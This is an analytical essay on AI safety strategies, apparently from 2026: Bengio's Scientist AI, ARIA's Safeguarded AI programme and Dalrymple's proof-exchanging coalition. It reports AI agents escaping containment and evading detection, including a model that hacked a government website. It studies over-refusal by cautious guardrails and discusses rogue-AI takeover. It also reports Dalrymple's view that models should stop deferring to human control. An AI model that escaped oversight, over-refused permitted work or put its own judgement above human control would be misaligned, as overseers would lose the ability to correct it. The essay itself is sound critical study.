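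In 2026 AI agents escaped their containment while working on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection, as Bengio recounts in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*. This makes Dalrymple's "easy" hard to accept, though it doesn't refute him, since he is talking about containers that nobody has built yet. The fear of spies gives a company good reason to keep outsiders out, but it is an imperfect motive for containment because the company also wants to sell agents that can act on the outside world. An AI that only designs masks needs no such access, which should make it easier to contain. If it escaped anyway, the proofs of uniqueness would offer no protection, since they limit only what comes out through the checker.

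### An AI that answers with probabilities

Answers in much of science can't be proved because the evidence fits several theories. Nobody can prove in advance that a new drug will work in patients over 80, but a good estimate would still be valuable. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who co-wrote the 2024 position paper on guaranteed safe AI, wants to build an AI that provides such estimates and has no goals of its own.

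In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this design Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain its data, weigh them against each other, and answer questions with probabilities. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AIs, and support research on building smarter AI safely. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns a probability of 0.05.

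Its training would differ from a chatbot's. The developers would turn most of the training text into records of who claimed what, so that the AI learned from the claims without imitating the people who made them. They would also never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, because an AI rewarded for accurate forecasts might try to make the world easier to predict.

Even without such a reward, some forecasts come true because people act on them. If the AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either forecast would be correct, so the AI would in effect decide what happened to the bank. An alternative proposed in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence.

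In Bengio's design, as in Dalrymple's, every question has one right answer, which for Bengio is the probability that follows from the data and the starting assumptions. Calculating it exactly is usually infeasible, so the AI returns an approximation, which no program can check the way it could check a proof. If the AI gives probabilities to three decimal places, each reply can also carry about 10 bits of information. Unlike Dalrymple's box, which should work even with a hostile AI inside, Bengio's approach works only if training doesn't produce one.

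*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. The paper groups all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

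This inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. The researchers argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate the danger in many answers in a coordinated way. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of either number in a real system.

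The result doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper also doesn't provide the program that would turn ordinary text into suitable training data. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### What caution costs

The first product would be a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated risk is too high. The system would apply the same test to its own answers. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. It also estimates a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

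How much such a guardrail blocks depends on how seriously it takes unlikely theories. Suppose three theories predict the harm from an action, and the guardrail blocks anything with a risk above 1%:

| Theory | Chance that it is true | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% |

The average risk, weighted by the chance of each theory, is about 0.6%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. A guardrail that uses the worst of the three theories puts the risk at 50% and blocks the action. If theory 3 is true, only the second guardrail prevents a 50% risk of disaster. In the other 99% of cases, it blocks an action that was safe enough.

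Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, using 10,000 rounds of a simple computer game. A player earned rewards by choosing among ten actions, but any reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the round. The most cautious guardrail, which used even unlikely theories, rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. This held even when the researchers raised the level of risk it would accept. When the guardrail used only the most likely theories, it rarely rejected an action and explosions were common. Intermediate settings performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging over all the theories.

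The game exaggerates how much reward caution sacrifices, because the largest rewards were the dangerous ones. It also included a guardrail that was given the true theory, which almost eliminated explosions when its risk limit was low enough. Better knowledge would therefore reduce that sacrifice. But a limit on each action's risk can be misleading even with perfect knowledge. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion during a full round of 25 moves would be about 93%.

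This is still the best measurement of how much cautious probability bounds reduce performance, and it comes from a toy problem. The researchers list excessive caution as an unsolved problem, and LawZero's list of publications from November 2026 includes no measurement from a working Scientist AI.

Ordinary AI models give some idea of how often a cautious system might refuse harmless requests. *SciHazard* (2026) tested how models handle questions about hazardous science. GPT-5.4 refused 26% of the harmless questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 75% of the harmless questions but only 55% of the harmful ones. Rates this high suggest that the harmless questions closely resembled the harmful ones. Developers have since released newer models, and neither of the two tested here is a Scientist AI. Still, it would be hard to persuade any laboratory to use a guardrail that blocked three quarters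 of legitimate research questions.

Scientist AI could do some work that Dalrymple's scheme can't. A researcher could ask how likely a new training method is to produce a deceptive model, without first defining deception mathematically. But evidence is scarcest and plausible theories differ most on questions like this, so a cautious guardrail would probably forbid many of the experiments that could settle them. A less careful developer could run the same experiments without a guardrail.

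## How Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changed its aim

A guardrail can't protect against AI whose developers refuse to install it. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British research agency ARIA, began in 2024 with a plan for getting every developer to install one. Its leaders had spent years working on verified AI, so they had strong reason to resist the critics. By May 2026 they no longer expected the world to adopt their method in time, though they still thought the proofs were worth having.

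### The plan to make caution pay

The programme's first director, Dalrymple, wanted in his original thesis to show that an AI behind a proof-checking gatekeeper could beat existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where deploying it fully would be worth billions of pounds.

The money was meant to help bring about an agreement. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple wrote that the prevailing belief was that a safe route would take 30 years of research and earn 3% of what unrestricted AI could. A successful programme would change those figures to 13 years and 6%. The main players might then agree to use their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, use it to build defences against rogue AI, and lift the restriction once the world was safe enough.

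He supported this hope with a game between two players, who each choose the safe route or the mainstream one. Winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. He assumed that the mainstream route ends in an accident half the time and the safe route 0.6% of the time. A cautious player wins against an unrestricted rival only 5% of the time, and whoever loses to unrestricted AI keeps a tenth of the value. The safe route takes ten years and earns about 17% as much as unrestricted AI during them. It still preserves about two thirds of the total value, because most of the value comes later. One player can then expect:

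| Player's choice | If the rival is cautious | If the rival is unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream route | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. They stay cautious if they trust each other and otherwise race, even though both would prefer caution.

Much depends on the 50% accident risk. Dalrymple chose that figure because it is the least confident estimate when there are only two possible outcomes, an accident or no accident, and did not derive it from evidence about AI.

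### What ARIA changed

ARIA first gave up training its own specialised AI. It had invited organisations to apply by 1 October 2025 for a single £18 million grant to do all the programme's machine-learning research, but it stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was supposed to produce, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

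That helped the method, since the abilities would arrive without ARIA paying for them, but it was bad for the plan, because a gatekeeper can't control access to abilities that anyone can get from a chatbot. In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled its next call for systems to run grids, supply chains and other physical operations. Those systems were supposed to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains on its programme page that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

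Dalrymple stepped down as director in spring 2026 and became a technical advisor. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over. Ammann wrote in her May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would therefore focus on resilience. The £18 million went to general tools for modelling and proof.

Resilience was already a goal in 2024, but Dalrymple expected to build it up while the main players held back their unrestricted AI, whereas Ammann's version has to work without any such restraint.

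She put cybersecurity first. ARIA's 20 May call for proposals offered £20 million, about a third of the programme's budget. The teams work in eight-week rounds, spending the first six weeks building and verifying a component. A red team that has watched them work then attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week choosing the next target. By October ARIA had funded eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start in September, so they can have finished at most one round by early December.

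### Why Dalrymple gave up on agreement

In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that researchers would develop a safe method of using AI and that international coordination would make everyone with enough computing power follow it. He no longer thinks everyone would adopt the method, though he still thinks it is technically feasible wherever people can reliably audit the specifications.

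Part of the problem is time. In 2022 he estimated that the method would take five to ten years, which other people thought absurdly quick. That puts completion between 2027 and 2032, but he says the method would have had to be ready by now to keep extremely dangerous AI from being deployed.

Dalrymple also blames politics. Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a crash programme to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He thinks this rules out a joint slowdown even if the programme fails, because Chinese leaders have good reason to expect it to succeed. Governments and companies also see AI as less dangerous than they did in 2024. He says coordination would be very easy if everyone believed that the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more.

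That figure comes from his 2024 game, and the result depends on it. If his other numbers stay the same, a player does better by cheating on a cautious rival once the accident risk falls below about 34%. At a 10% risk, a player gets 0.89 by cheating and 0.66 by keeping the agreement. Two cautious players would still do better than two racing ones, who get 0.50 each, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement.

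Dalrymple goes further and says that some players would now prefer a race even to everyone slowing down. In the game, this preference requires a less painful defeat as well as a low accident risk. If the risk is 5% and the loser keeps half the value, a race is worth 0.71 to each player, which is more than mutual caution is worth. The result depends on what players believe about the risk, so they will race anyway if they underestimate it.

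He does think the United States and China could agree to offer the strongest models only to vetted organisations, or only with filters against misuse, because the deal would let both keep racing to develop AI. Fewer people would then have access to dangerous AI, but the deal would not stop anyone from building it.

### A coalition of AIs that exchange proofs

Dalrymple now expects many well-behaved AIs as well as rogue ones, and he wants proof tools to help the well-behaved ones work together to defend everyone. Suppose an AI at one company writes part of a phone's operating system and sends it with a proof to an AI at another company. The second AI can check the proof and use the code without trusting whoever wrote it. Large numbers of agents could rebuild the security software of phones, laptops and browsers this way. The agents would cover their costs mainly by making business software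 and spend some of their time on these public goods.

This exchange works even if the first AI is hostile, so the proof doesn't show that the first AI is well-behaved. A rogue AI could contribute flawless code for a year and learn the coalition's plans. The members also have to decide what to build, whether a specification is right and whom to help, and those decisions depend on their values. The coalition therefore still needs aligned AI, because its proofs about code don't show whether a member has good values or can be trusted with its plans.

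Dalrymple has several reasons for expecting enough of it. He believes that some moral claims are truer than others and that wise minds tend to converge on them. He also thinks that good traits go together inside a language model. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began praising Hitler, and Dalrymple infers that training a model in one virtue improves it in others. He adds that companies have a commercial reason to avoid misalignment, since misaligned products sell badly.

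The insecure-code result is evidence that traits are connected in the models researchers have studied, but it doesn't show that they will stay connected in much more capable ones. Dalrymple grants that a sudden break with earlier behaviour would be "a completely different story". Much of his confidence comes from his own long conversations with models, which he admits is evidence he can't pass on to anyone else. He now puts the chance of doom below 5%, and he would like developers to stop training models to defer to human control and to let the models use their own moral judgement. If he is wrong about the models' values, this change would remove a safeguard.

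Dalrymple also argues that if 20 AIs work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of turning against the task, a majority will never do so. That is right if the failures are independent, since the chance of 11 or more on the same day is about 2 in 10^28. But if all 20 are copies with one shared flaw and turn together, the chance is 1 in 1,000 each day and about 31% over a year. Dalrymple accepts this and wants between 5 and 31 centres of power, with different instructions and different underlying models. Models from different companies may still share flaws if the companies train them in similar ways.

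Nobody has started such a coalition, and Dalrymple calls how it would begin "a bit of a gap in my strategy". His best guess is that somebody will find a way to start one by chance, perhaps with a platform where AI agents meet and their owners make money from the cooperation.

Ammann claims much less. She wants tools that help people use AI without trusting it blindly, and one of her open questions is whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, her verified components would still be correct, though people would get less help making new ones, whereas Dalrymple's coalition would have no reliable members.

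### How much ARIA conceded to the critics

ARIA has largely conceded that its programme won't prevent dangerous AI. Dalrymple says outright that it is too late to avoid rogue AI, and the programme no longer depends on getting rivals to hold back. He and Ammann gave up on universal adoption, but neither says that a gatekeeper would have been too weak if every major developer had used one. Yudkowsky's objection was about the competitor who doesn't adopt one, so the critics can fairly count this change as support for their view. Ammann still hopes, more modestly, that working examples will change what governments and standards bodies think is achievable.

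The specification claim is harder to score. In 2024 Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three strands to refute a particular sceptical belief, and two of the strands never reached their test:

| Strand | Belief it was meant to refute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | ARIA expanded it, and it runs to the end of 2027 |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | ARIA stopped it before awarding the main grant |
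| Applications | Even if it could compete, nobody would use it | ARIA moved it from physical systems to cybersecurity |

ARIA cancelled the work on physical systems, but not because anyone had failed to specify them. The existing projects on grids and supply chains continued to their planned end, and Ammann's thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. However, the programme will now produce less evidence about physical systems than it promised, including evidence that could have disproved the claim that they are too hard to specify.

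Ammann concedes that for models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. A proof might then show that two parts of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, but the model could still be wrong about how the disease spreads. Even in cybersecurity, ARIA pays for a red team partly because a specification may leave something out.

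The power claim held up worst, because ordinary commercial models provided the ability that ARIA had planned to develop, and attackers could use them too. ARIA's call for proposals cites Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

### Whether many narrow uses add up

Ammann responds to the charge of narrowness in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by arguing that the workflow for producing verified applications is general. If people can use the same modelling language, proof search and checker for secure hardware, software, water supplies and transport, many narrow applications could together protect most of what a society depends on.

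For software, the estimate looks encouraging. People had to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and theorem statements to judge what the xv6 proof covers. A thousand similar components would have 4.6 million lines. At 100 lines an hour, reading them carefully would take 46,000 hours, or about 26 person-years. One country could easily supply the labour, even if several people had to read every line.

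One verified component can also protect many systems. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. A verified version of the software that runs PHP programs could have removed such flaws from every site that installed it.

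The workflow doesn't scale as well in other fields, because it makes proofs easier to produce but doesn't supply the science. An epidemic model needs data on how a particular disease spreads, and no proof tool can produce them. The limits Ammann sets also exclude anything that depends on what particular individuals do, including persuasion, blackmail and most politics.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, said he always struggles to get from small proofs to safety on a large scale. One answer is to use the conclusion of one proof as an assumption in another. For example, a bound on electricity demand fails if an attacker switches on 100,000 car chargers at once. If the chargers' software were proved to obey only signed commands, the proof about the grid could rely on that. Proofs linked this way can guarantee more than they could separately, but they still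 depend on unproved assumptions, such as that no thief has the signing key. With 20 independent assumptions, each 99% likely, the chance that all of them hold is about 82%.

Even in cybersecurity, the field most favourable to proofs, ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of attacks comes from those that don't rely on phishing, other tricks on people or compromised suppliers. Perfect software would leave the other 60% to 70%, and attackers would put more effort into tricking people and compromising suppliers once they could no longer exploit software flaws.

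Ammann's reply therefore holds for computers and much of the infrastructure that runs on them. It doesn't make the original plan workable, because that plan depended on rivals holding back.

### Resilience when nobody holds back

The British government has reached a similar position without relying on proofs. According to the Straits Times, the government plans to spend another £120 million on its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models, and £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The combined £220 million is nearly four times Safeguarded AI's budget. Two government pilots have already helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These repairs help immediately, whereas ARIA's projects may take until November 2027.

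The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the general case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that however quickly AI improves, its effects will be limited by how slowly people and organisations change the way they work. If they are right, defenders have more time than the speed of AI progress suggests. The same slowness would delay the defences, though. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a useful AI system may also take five years to replace its old software, while attackers can adopt new tools without going through a slow purchasing process.

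In a 2025 comment under Ammann's post, a sceptic, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, welcomed better software security but said "it's not really an AI safety agenda", while allowing that it can be part of one. Another commenter answered that a laboratory might one day use a powerful AI to slow everyone else down, and that this would fail if a hostile state had stolen a copy. Security would then matter for prevention too, but only if the laboratory used its AI that way. Verified containment could also help where AI is developed, though only in laboratories that adopt it. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. ARIA's project on containing agents addresses this kind of escape.

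Resilience looks much weaker against a superintelligence. A third commenter, after working through ways to limit what a boxed AI could tell people, concluded that "none of this stops us going extinct". The commenter gives no argument, but Yudkowsky's air conditioner example suggests one. A proof holds for the component it covers, whoever attacks it, but a whole society is safe only if people have thought of every way to harm it. A mind that knows more science than they do could find ways they missed. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind, since her proposal excludes AI that can discover new physics by computation alone.

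Dalrymple answers that the defenders will have very capable AI too. That works only if no rogue AI gets far ahead of the rest. The race between developers made him give up on an agreement to slow down, but he takes some comfort from it because it leaves no single leader who could take over the world.
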